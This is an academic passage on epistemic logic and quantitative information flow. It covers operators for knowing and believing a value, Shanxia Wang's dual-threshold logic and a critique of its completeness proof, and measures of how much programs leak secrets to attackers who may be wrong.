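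This threshold applies to the proportion of the agent's answers that are true, whereas the one in B^θ applies to her credence in an answer. The results do not suggest that people can know falsehoods, since false beliefs counted against Sue and most participants denied that she knew PaperWorld sold the newspaper.

Yang (2023), in *Knowledge-wh and False Belief Sensitivity*, compares logics with and without George's extra condition. If φ(x) means that place x sells the newspaper, George's proposal is

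∃x K φ(x) ∧ ∀x(B φ(x) → φ(x)).

The first half requires the agent to know that some particular place sells the newspaper, and the second requires all her beliefs about where it is sold to be true. Yang also considers accounts on which true belief is enough. Suppose Bob learns how to change a light bulb from a book full of errors, in which this one instruction is correct only because of a misprint. His belief that the method works seems too lucky to be knowledge, yet he seems to know how to change a light bulb.

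In Yang's models, anyone who believes something also believes that she knows it. Someone who wrongly believes that PaperWorld sells Italian newspapers therefore believes that she knows where to buy one, even on the version that adds George's condition. She can't tell that the condition fails by examining her own beliefs.

A departure time is simpler, because a train has only one. If a traveller knows when the train leaves and her beliefs are consistent, she cannot also believe that it leaves at another time, so the problem about mixed beliefs doesn't arise.

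### From "knows whether" to "knows that"

If knowledge requires truth, we can define knowing that p in terms of knowing whether p:

K p ↔ (p ∧ the agent knows whether p).

From left to right, the truth axiom supplies p. From right to left, it rules out her knowing not-p, so she must know p.

Without the truth axiom, the second half of this argument fails, as the traveller's two-world model for belief shows. The only accessible world is w1, where her train leaves at 9:10, but in the actual world, w2, it leaves at 9:40. Let q be the proposition that the train leaves at 9:40. At w2, q is true and she has settled whether q, because she believes not-q, but she does not believe q.

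No other definition of this kind would work either, as Fan and colleagues' result about expressive power implies. *Beyond knowing that*, Yanjing Wang's (2016) survey of logics for such attitudes, shows why with a pair of models, and a similar argument applies to the traveller. Consider w2 alongside a second model with a single world, accessible from itself, where q is true. An agent with only one accessible world has settled every question, so every formula of the form "she has settled whether ..." is true in both cases. Since q is also true in both, they agree on every formula built from q and such formulas. But she believes q only in the second case, so no formula of this kind can mean that she believes q.

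Fan and colleagues also found that belief can be defined for an agent who has at least one open question. If the traveller has not settled whether it will rain, she believes q exactly when she has settled both whether q and whether "if it rains, then q". If she had settled on not-q instead, "if it rains, then q" would be true in the accessible worlds where it does not rain and false in those where it does, so she would not have settled it.

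Truth also affects which inferences are valid when the language contains only "knows whether". If p is true, and an agent knows both whether p and whether "if p, then r", she knows whether r. The same inference fails for settled belief. The traveller believes that the train does not leave at 9:40, so, by the classical rule for "if", she has also settled that if it leaves at 9:40, it will rain. The train does leave at 9:40, but she has not settled whether it will rain.

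### Knowing a value

In 1989, Jan Plaza introduced an operator for knowing a value. One of his examples was a puzzle in which one person learns the sum of two numbers, another learns their product, and they work out the numbers from each other's remarks about whether they know them.

The formula Kv t expresses the condition from the first section that a term t, such as "the departure time" or "the password", has the same value in every accessible world. In first-order notation, Kv t is ∃x K(t = x). It is stronger than K ∃x(t = x), which requires only that the agent know t has some value. The traveller knows that her train leaves at some time even when she does not know which.

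The operator can also describe what people know about one another's knowledge. Ann can know that Bob knows the password without knowing it herself. But if she knows that Bob knows *that* the password is "swordfish", the truth axiom implies that she also knows the password is "swordfish".

With only three possible departure times, we would not need a new operator, since Kv t would be equivalent to

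K(t = 9:10) ∨ K(t = 9:40) ∨ K(t = 10:10).

But suppose that t can be any whole number. A formula has finite length, so a disjunction of this kind includes only finitely many values. Choose a number n that is not among them, and a model where t equals n in every accessible world. Kv t is then true, but every part of the disjunction is false. Knowing whether is different because it has only two possible answers.

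### Agreement on the wrong value

The definition of Kv t does not refer to the actual value of t, but under the truth axiom the actual world is one of the worlds that agree on the value, so the agreed value is correct. Two people who both know the departure time must therefore have the same time in mind.

In the model of the traveller's belief, the same definition is satisfied by a wrong answer. Since w1 is the only accessible world, all accessible worlds agree that t is 9:10. She has settled on a value for t without knowing the true one. Someone who had settled on 10:10 would also satisfy the definition.

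Logicians have studied this clause with and without requiring the actual world to be accessible. They mostly use a conditional version. For example, someone who has forgotten which of his passwords he used for a website still knows the password *given that* it has four digits, if he has only ever had one four-digit password. Ding (2016), in *Axiomatization and complexity of modal logic with knowing-what operator*, gives axioms for the conditional operator on models with no conditions on accessibility. He writes □ instead of K because the operator need not represent knowledge on such models.

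The table compares Ding's axioms with those of the standard S5 system of Yanjing Wang and Jie Fan. The formula ∇(p, t) means t has the same value in all accessible worlds where p is true, so Kv t is the special case in which p is a tautology. The formula ◇p means p is true in at least one accessible world. Of the S5 axioms already listed, both systems include K, and only Wang and Fan's includes 4 and 5; the table shows the rest.

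| Axiom | What it means for values | S5 | Ding |
|---|---|---|---|
| □(p → q) → (∇(q, t) → ∇(p, t)) | If t has one value throughout the q-worlds, it has one value in any part of them. | Yes | Yes |
| ∇(⊥, t), where ⊥ is a contradiction | No accessible worlds satisfy a contradiction, so none disagree. | Yes | Yes |
| ◇(p ∧ q) ∧ ∇(p, t) ∧ ∇(q, t) → ∇(p ∨ q, t) | If the p-worlds and the q-worlds each agree on a value and some world is in both groups, the two values are the same. | Yes | Yes |
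| □p → p | The agreed value is correct. | Yes | No |
| ∇(p, t) → □∇(p, t) | An agent who knows the value given p knows that she does. | Yes | No |

Ding therefore keeps all the principles about when values agree and drops only truth and introspection. This also makes it easier to prove that the axioms are complete, meaning that they yield every valid formula. The formulas never mention particular values, so a model built for the proof must specify each term's actual value at each world and the value each agent attributes to it under each condition. In the S5 proof, these two values must match whenever the condition is true and the agent knows the value given that condition. Ding does not need them to match, so he can deal with each agent more independently. He also proves that testing whether a formula is true in some model is PSPACE-complete, so it is no harder in general than for the basic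 modal logic K.

Gu and Wang (2016), in *"Knowing value" logic as a normal modal logic*, simplify the models by leaving out the values. An agent fails to know the value of t exactly when t has different values in two accessible worlds, so the models only need to record which pairs of accessible worlds differ on t, subject to a few conditions. The main one is that if two accessible worlds differ on t, any third must differ from at least one of them. Gu and Wang prove that if no conditions are placed on accessibility for knowledge, the same formulas are valid as in the models with values, up to a change of notation.

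Because the language describes only agreement, it can't always distinguish knowing a value from being settled on a wrong one. Suppose we change the traveller's model so that the train also leaves at 9:10 in w2, which makes her answer correct. Since w2 is not accessible from either world, every formula about which values agree keeps its truth value. To express the difference, we need formulas such as t = 9:10. With the truth axiom, knowing that t = 9:10 is equivalent to t = 9:10 together with knowing the value of t, just as K p is equivalent to p together with knowing whether p. Without the axiom, both equivalences fail because the agent can be settled on a wrong answer.

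Being settled on an answer, even a wrong one, requires that the answer be the same in every accessible world. A traveller who leaves all three departure times open does not meet this condition, even if her credence in 9:10 is 0.95. Shanxia Wang replaces this requirement with a probability threshold for a single value.

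## High confidence in a value that may be wrong

Shanxia Wang's dual-threshold logic, published in March 2026, allows an agent to be settled on a value without ruling out every alternative. Suppose the privacy attacker in Wang's motivating case gives asthma a credence of 0.62, diabetes 0.23 and epilepsy 0.15, and the patient actually has diabetes. The attacker doesn't know the diagnosis in the sense of Kv t, because the diagnosis differs between the worlds she leaves open. But she considers asthma clearly the most likely, and she may act on that belief.

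Wang describes her state with an operator for values, written here as Bv^η t. It is true at a world if exactly one value d meets the condition

credence in (t = d) ≥ η.

At a threshold of 0.6, only asthma passes, so Bv^0.6 t is true of the attacker. Asthma is the wrong answer, but the definition doesn't involve the actual value of t. At 0.65, no value passes, so Bv^0.65 t is false.

The logic also contains the operator B^θ for propositions. The logic is called "dual-threshold" because the two operators' thresholds have different ranges. Wang lets θ be any fraction from 0 to 1 but requires η to be greater than one half.

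If the threshold η is greater than one half, at most one value of a term t can pass it. A term has only one value at each world, so for two different values d and e, no world belongs to both "t = d" and "t = e", and the agent's credences in them add up to at most 1. If both credences were at least η, they would add up to at least 2η, which is more than 1. So for these thresholds, "exactly one value passes" means the same as "at least one value passes". The argument fails when η is exactly one half, since heads and tails both pass for a fair coin.

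### Lowering the threshold

To see why Wang excludes lower thresholds, suppose that another attacker gives asthma 0.42, diabetes 0.37 and epilepsy 0.21.

| Threshold | Diagnoses that pass | Exactly one passes | At least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | None | No | No |
| 0.40 | Asthma | Yes | Yes |
| 0.35 | Asthma, diabetes | No | Yes |
| 0.20 | All three | No | Yes |

If Wang's definition applied at these thresholds, the attacker would be settled on a diagnosis at 0.40 but not at 0.35, so lowering the threshold would remove the attitude. In general, exactly one value passes when η is above the second-highest credence and no higher than the highest. For the first attacker, that means any threshold above 0.23 and up to 0.62.

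By the lowering law, this never happens with B^θ p.

The difference comes from the words "exactly one". If the definition required only that *at least* one value pass, lowering the threshold could never destroy the attitude, as the last column shows. The "exactly one" clause has the same effect with propositions. Suppose someone counts as settled on whether it will rain if exactly one of "it will rain" and "it won't" has credence of at least θ. If her credences are 0.6 and 0.4, she is settled at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.3, where both answers pass. So lowering a threshold can destroy an attitude whenever the definition requires one candidate to pass and its rivals to fail, whether the candidates are diagnoses or answers to a yes-or-no question.

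Wang concludes that a single logic can treat both kinds of attitude only if its language reflects this difference in how their thresholds behave. That seems too strong, because with an "at least one" clause, both operators could use every threshold from 0 to 1 and obey the same lowering law. The disadvantage is that an attacker torn between asthma and diabetes would then satisfy the value operator at 0.35, but would not normally be described as "settled on a value".

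The "exactly one" clause has another odd effect when the threshold is below one half. Suppose a database records only whether a disease is respiratory, so diabetes and epilepsy both count as "not respiratory". The second attacker gives "respiratory" a credence of 0.42 and "not respiratory" 0.58. At a threshold of 0.40, only one diagnosis passes, but both categories do. She would be settled on the exact diagnosis but not on whether it is respiratory, even though the diagnosis determines the category. This can't happen above one half, because the category of the favoured diagnosis is at least as probable as the diagnosis itself, so it also passes, and no other category can.

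Excluding lower thresholds also excludes some values that are far more probable than any alternative. Suppose an attacker gives asthma a probability of 0.45 and spreads the remaining 0.55 evenly over a hundred other diseases. Asthma is more than eighty times as probable as any other disease, but she isn't settled on it at any threshold above one half. Lin and Kelly's rule for belief, which compares the probabilities of competing possibilities, would let her believe that the disease is asthma if she rejects any disease at least fifty times less probable than the most probable one. Wang leaves a theory of lower thresholds to future work.

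### Differences that remain above one half

A person can also be confident that two values are equal without being settled on either value. A burglar may be certain that a house's alarm code is the same as its gate code but have no idea what either code is. If t and s are the two codes, B^1(t = s) is true, but Bv^η t is false for every η in Wang's range.

Conversely, someone can be settled on a value that the language has no name for. Terms such as "the diagnosis" can have different values at different worlds, and Wang's language doesn't include a fixed name for each possible value. If "the diagnosis" is its only term, a formula can express that the attacker has settled on a diagnosis, but no formula expresses that she has settled on asthma. If there were finitely many possible values, each with a fixed name, then Bv^η t would be equivalent to a disjunction of the form

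B^η(t = asthma) ∨ B^η(t = diabetes) ∨ B^η(t = epilepsy).

As with Kv t, no finite disjunction of this kind is enough when t can be any whole number.

A person can also be nearly certain that the value is one of several without favouring any of them. The second attacker has credence 0.79 that the disease is asthma or diabetes, but credence below 0.5 in each diagnosis.

The lottery paradox also works differently for values. Beliefs that particular tickets will lose can all pass a high threshold even though they can't all be true, but at most one belief of the form "The winning number is n" can pass. A problem does arise with two quantities. Suppose an attacker has credence 0.62 in one diagnosis and 0.7 in one postcode, and treats the two as independent. At a threshold of 0.6 she is settled on the diagnosis and on the postcode, but not on the pair, in which her credence is only about 0.43. Being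 settled therefore lacks a property of Kv, since anyone who knows two values in the sense of Kv also knows the pair. B^θ fails to be closed under conjunction in the same way.

For a continuous quantity, typically no exact value passes at all. Bjorn's bathroom scale, with its bell curve of errors, can make him 95% confident that his weight lies within a pound of the reading, but his credence in any exact weight is 0. (Wang's models assign a probability to every set of worlds, which a bell curve ordinarily doesn't, so the example needs slightly more general models.)

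The natural fix is to round his weight to the nearest pound, but then whether he is settled on a value depends on where the reading falls. If the scale reads 175.0, his credence that the rounded weight is 175 is about 0.68, so he is settled on it at a threshold of 0.6. If it reads 175.5, his credence is about 0.48 in 175 and the same in 176, so he isn't settled on either, even though the scale is just as precise. A proposition about an interval avoids this problem because we can centre the interval on the reading.

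### Requiring the right value

A factive version of Wang's operator would hold at a world if the agent's credence in the *actual* value of t is at least η. This is the counterpart, for values, of true confidence in a proposition, p ∧ B^θ p.

| Credences in asthma, diabetes, epilepsy | Actual disease | Threshold | Exactly one value passes | Factive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62, 0.23, 0.15 | Asthma | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
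| 0.62, 0.23, 0.15 | Diabetes | 0.60 | Yes, asthma | No |
| 0.42, 0.37, 0.21 | Diabetes | 0.35 | No, two pass | Yes |

Above one half, the factive version holds exactly when Bv^η t holds and the favoured value is correct. Below one half, either can hold without the other, as the last two rows would show if the threshold in the last row were 0.40. The factive version needs neither a uniqueness clause nor a minimum threshold. Only one value is actual, so the definition always tests a single credence, and lowering the threshold never destroys the attitude. Wang's operator needs its restriction because nothing else in its definition picks out a value.

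As with true confidence, an agent can't generally tell by introspection whether she satisfies the factive version. Even if the first attacker is certain of her own credences, her credence that she satisfies it at a threshold of 0.6 is only 0.62.

The factive version suits some secrets better than others. *Privacy engineering* is mostly concerned with what attackers get right, and *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) treats attackers with wrong prior beliefs as a lesser concern, because their mistakes hinder them in recovering users' data. That is reasonable for passwords, since a wrong one won't let an attacker log in, but less so for diagnoses, because an attacker who is wrong about someone's diagnosis can still do damage.

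Another reason to prefer a non-factive condition applies even if the only aim is to keep the truth hidden. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* considers a rule under which a database rejects a query if answering it would leave the attacker with a credence above 0.15 in the actual secret. However, a rejection under this rule can itself reveal information.

Suppose the limit is 0.6, and the attacker, whose credences are 0.42 in asthma, 0.37 in diabetes and 0.21 in epilepsy, asks whether the patient has epilepsy. If the answer is no, her credence in asthma rises to about 0.53 and her credence in diabetes to about 0.47. Both are within the limit, so the database answers. If the patient has epilepsy, a truthful answer would make her certain, so the database refuses. An attacker who knows the rule can work out from the refusal that the patient has epilepsy.

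The proposed solution is to check the limit for every possible secret and reject the query if answering would break the limit for any of them. The database therefore rejects the epilepsy question whatever disease the patient has. If the database always answers truthfully and each secret determines the answer, this is the same as requiring that no possible answer give the attacker too high a credence in *any* value, right or wrong. The rule is meant to protect the true value, but it no longer depends on which value is true.

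That condition has to use "at least one" instead of "exactly one". Suppose the limit is 0.15 and an attacker has narrowed the secret down to two equally likely values, with a credence of 0.5 in each. Both values exceed the limit, so the "exactly one" condition would not be met even though the secret is hardly safe.

### The axioms

Wang's basic system combines ordinary propositional logic and the laws of identity with axioms for the two threshold operators. For B^θ, it has the laws of lowering, implication and exclusion, and the trivial axiom B^0 p. Putting B^θ before any theorem gives another theorem, so agents are certain of every theorem. An extended system adds the law of addition for sentences that the agent is certain are mutually exclusive, and allows substitution between sentences that she is certain are equivalent.

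Only two axioms mention the value operator, apart from the instances of ordinary logic:

- **Substitution.** B^1(t = s) → (Bv^η t ↔ Bv^η s). If an agent is certain that two terms have the same value, she is settled on the value of one if and only if she is settled on the value of the other.
- **Lowering.** Bv^η t → Bv^ζ t, if ½ < ζ ≤ η. The proof is that the value that passes η also passes ζ, and no other value can.

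Wang proves that both systems are sound, so everything provable in them is true at every world of every model. They are not complete, since some formulas are true in all models but not provable. For example, suppose an agent has credence 0.95 that the alarm code is the same as the gate code, and is settled on the alarm code at 0.95. By the laws of probability, she must have credence of at least 0.9 in the same value for the gate code, so she is also settled on the gate code at 0.9. The systems can't prove this because the substitution axiom applies only when she is certain that the codes are the same, and the lowering axiom never connects different terms.

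The axioms for propositions are also incomplete. Anyone with a credence below 0.5 in p has a credence above 0.5 in not-p, so ¬B^0.5 p → B^0.5 ¬p is true in every model. Yet the axioms don't imply this formula, because they all remain true if we replace credences with degrees of necessity from possibility theory, while the formula can be false. When p and not-p are both fully possible, each has a degree of necessity of 0, which is below 0.5, so the formula is false.

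### The completeness theorem

Wang fills such gaps by adding axioms chosen separately for each formula. In outline, the procedure is:

1. Take the formula's parts, their negations, and the equations between its terms.
2. List the *types*, which are the consistent ways of accepting or rejecting each item.
3. For each type and each agent, check whether probabilities could be distributed over the types, and values assigned to the terms, so that the agent has the attitudes the type requires. Discard the type if this is impossible. Repeat the check with the types that are left until no more have to go.
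4. For each discarded type, add an axiom that rules out the combination of attitudes that caused the trouble.

The resulting system is complete, meaning that any formula it does not refute is true at some world of some model. Wang proves this by building a model from infinitely many copies of each type that remains after step 3.

Step 3 provides too few values. Wang allows only as many values as the formula has terms, which is enough for all the terms to differ from one another at a single world, but not for one term to differ between worlds. If t is the only term, there is only one value, and it receives all the probability.

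The formula ¬Bv^0.6 t means that the agent is not settled on the value of t at a threshold of 0.6. It holds only if every value has a probability below 0.6. The only value available has probability 1, so the procedure discards every type that contains the formula. Step 4 then adds an axiom equivalent to Bv^0.6 t. The system therefore proves that every agent is settled on the value of t.

A fair coin toss is a counterexample. Let t be the result of the toss, and let the agent have credence 0.5 in each of heads and tails. Neither credence reaches 0.6, so ¬Bv^0.6 t is true in this model, although the system refutes it.

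The coin example shows that the system with the added axioms is not sound. Wang had proved soundness for the basic and extended systems but left this case open. The example is consistent with the completeness theorem, because completeness requires only that a system prove enough formulas, and even a system that proved every formula would be complete. But without soundness, the completeness theorem loses most of its interest.

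Allowing three values per term would repair this. Suppose the formula has n terms, so that 3n labels are available for values, and take any agent at any world of any model. The model may contain infinitely many values, but we can relabel them without changing which of the relevant formulas are true:

1. Give a permanent label to each value in which the agent has a credence above one half for some term. Each term has at most one such favourite, so this uses at most n labels.
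2. At any one world, the terms have at most n other values between them. A set of n labels is therefore enough to keep those values distinct from one another at that world.
3. Take two such sets of n labels. Divide the probability of each world equally between two copies, one labelled from the first set and the other from the second.

Relabelling leaves the favourites' credences unchanged. For any term, every other label has a credence of at most one half, because each new label appears in only one of the two copies, so no new favourites arise and each formula Bv^η t keeps its truth value. Relabelling also preserves which terms have the same value at each world. In the coin example, the two copies give the result two labels, each with probability 0.5.

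The procedure would therefore never discard a type that is true at some world of some model. The axioms it added would rule out only impossible combinations of attitudes, so the system would be sound. Wang's construction of a model from the surviving types still works with the larger set of values.

The procedure must also keep "less than θ" throughout when checking whether the probabilities exist, as Wang's definition of the requirements does. At one point in the proof, Wang relaxes this to "at most θ" and argues that the exclusion law makes the change harmless. But a type can contain both ¬B^0.5 p and ¬B^0.5 ¬p, since the axioms don't refute this combination. Probabilities of exactly 0.5 then pass the relaxed check, although no probabilities satisfy the original requirements.

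### Less certain and more accurate

Quantitative information flow is the field of computer science that measures how much programs reveal about secrets. Its researchers encountered the difference between a confident attacker and a correct one long before Wang. For many years, they usually measured how much a program reduced an attacker's uncertainty.

Clarkson, Myers and Schneider illustrate the problem in *Belief in Information Flow* with a password checker. The password is A, B or C. A usually reliable informant has told an attacker that it is A, so he gives A a credence of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each. The password is actually C, so when he tries A, the program rejects it. He then gives B and C a credence of 0.5 each.

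The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the credence in each possible value. Entropy is 0 for someone who is certain and about 1.58 bits for someone who finds three values equally likely. Clarkson and colleagues instead measure inaccuracy by −log₂ of the credence in the actual value, which is 0 for someone who is certain of the truth and grows without limit as that credence approaches 0.

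| | Before the attempt | After the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Credences in A, B, C | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Uncertainty (bits) | 0.16 | 1 |
| Inaccuracy (bits) | 6.64 | 1 |
| Bv^0.9 t | True, with A as the value | False |
| Credence in the actual password | 0.01 | 0.5 |

His uncertainty has grown by 0.84 bits, so the older measure gives a leak of −0.84 bits. But his belief is now much closer to the truth, and its inaccuracy has fallen by 5.64 bits. If he then tries B, the program rejects that too, and he becomes certain that the password is C.

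The leak of 5.64 bits is more than the two bits that are enough to store the password because he began with a strong false belief, which took a lot of information to correct. For a program that involves no chance, the leak equals −log₂ of the credence he gave to what he observed. He had given a rejection credence 0.02, and −log₂ 0.02 is about 5.64. If the password had been A, his success would have conveyed only 0.03 bits, because he was expecting it.

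Bv^0.9 t therefore depends on how certain the attacker is rather than how accurate he is. It is true when he is badly wrong and becomes false as he gets closer to the password. A security monitor that raised an alarm only when an attacker became confident in a value would miss the most dangerous change in this example.

Certainty and accuracy can also change in the same direction. Clarkson and colleagues describe a program that reports a secret bit correctly with probability 0.99 and otherwise reports the opposite bit. For an attacker who knows how the program works, the changes in certainty and accuracy depend on what he believed beforehand and whether the report is correct.

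| Credence in the actual bit, before → after | Report | Reduction in uncertainty (bits) | Gain in accuracy (bits) | Bv^0.9 t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.99 | Correct | 0.92 | 0.99 | Becomes true, with the right value |
| 0.5 → 0.01 | Wrong | 0.92 | −5.64 | Becomes true, with the wrong value |
| 0.99 → 0.5 | Wrong | −0.92 | −0.99 | Becomes false |
| 0.01 → 0.5 | Correct | −0.92 | 5.64 | Becomes false |

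In the second row, the attacker reasons correctly from a misleading report. His credences are the same as those of the attacker in the first row, whose report was correct.

### Guessing in one try

Accuracy in bits does not measure how likely an attacker is to guess the secret on the next attempt. In *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow*, Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi (2010) repeat Geoffrey Smith's objection that if the attacker's beliefs match the real probabilities, the measure of Clarkson and colleagues reduces to the older entropy-based measure, which can rank programs in the wrong order.

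Smith's example compares two programs that handle a secret number chosen at random. In a version with 16-bit numbers, the first program prints the whole number if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last three bits. By the entropy measure, the first leaks about 2.17 bits on average and the second 3 bits. But an attacker who gets one guess after seeing the output will be right about one time in eight with the first program and one time in 8,192 with the second.

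Smith proposed measuring *vulnerability*, the probability that an attacker guesses the secret in one try. If the attacker's probabilities are correct, this is the probability of the most likely value. So for thresholds above one half, Bv^η t is true when the vulnerability, calculated from the agent's own credences, is at least η.

But an attacker's credences can be wrong. Hamadou and colleagues therefore have her guess according to her beliefs, and they score the guess by the real probabilities. In one example, the secret is 0, 1, 2 or 3, all equally likely. The attacker receives a tip about whether the secret is odd or even, and trusts it completely. She then sees a program's output, which shows whether the secret is 0, is 3, or is either 1 or 2. If the output contradicts the tip, she ignores the tip.

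| Reliability of the tip | Chance of a correct guess from the tip alone | Chance after seeing the output |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.50 | 1 |
| Right 98% of the time | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0.50 |

Without any tip, her chances would be 0.25 before the output and 0.75 after it, so a bad tip is worse than none. If the tip is always wrong and the secret is 1, she learns from the output that the secret is 1 or 2 and believes the tip that it is even, so she becomes certain that it is 2. Her credences then satisfy Bv^1 t, the strongest form of Wang's operator, but she has no chance of guessing correctly.

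Even so, false tips are a weak defence here. The program corrects the attacker completely when the secret is 0 or 3, so she still succeeds half the time. A later version of this work, *Quantifying leakage in the presence of unreliable sources of information* (2017), considers misleading or outdated personal information that attackers find on social networks and online forums.

Comparisons between programs also depend on whether we score an attacker by her own credences or by something closer to the truth. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, imagine a company that answers questions about a health database, such as whether it contains a case of a particular disease. To protect privacy, a program gives the true answer with probability 2/3 and the opposite answer otherwise. The engineers then add a second step, which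 leaves "no" unchanged but turns "yes" into "no" half the time.

Suppose the true answer is "no", the first step changes it to "yes", and the second changes it back. An attacker who sees the result of the first step has credence 2/3 in "yes", while one who sees only the final result has credence 5/9 in "no". At a threshold of 0.6, only the first attacker is settled on an answer, and that answer is wrong, although the second attacker would guess correctly.

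The higher of the attackers' credences falls from about 0.67 to 0.56 after the second step, so by their own credences the secret has become safer. Soares and colleagues distinguish the belief that guides a guess from the *baseline*, the best information available about the secret, which is used to score the guess. The engineers know the true answer, so for them the first guess succeeds with probability 0 and the second with probability 1, which means the extra step helped the attackers in this run.

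It was reasonable for the engineers to add it. Nobody knows before the program runs what it will report, so an average over all the possible reports is the sensible guide. If both answers are equally likely at the start, an attacker who sees the first step's result guesses correctly 67% of the time, and one who sees only the final result guesses correctly 58% of the time. An attacker's credences are enough to calculate these averages when they match the real probabilities. But for a single run in which the secret is already fixed, those credences can be badly misleading.
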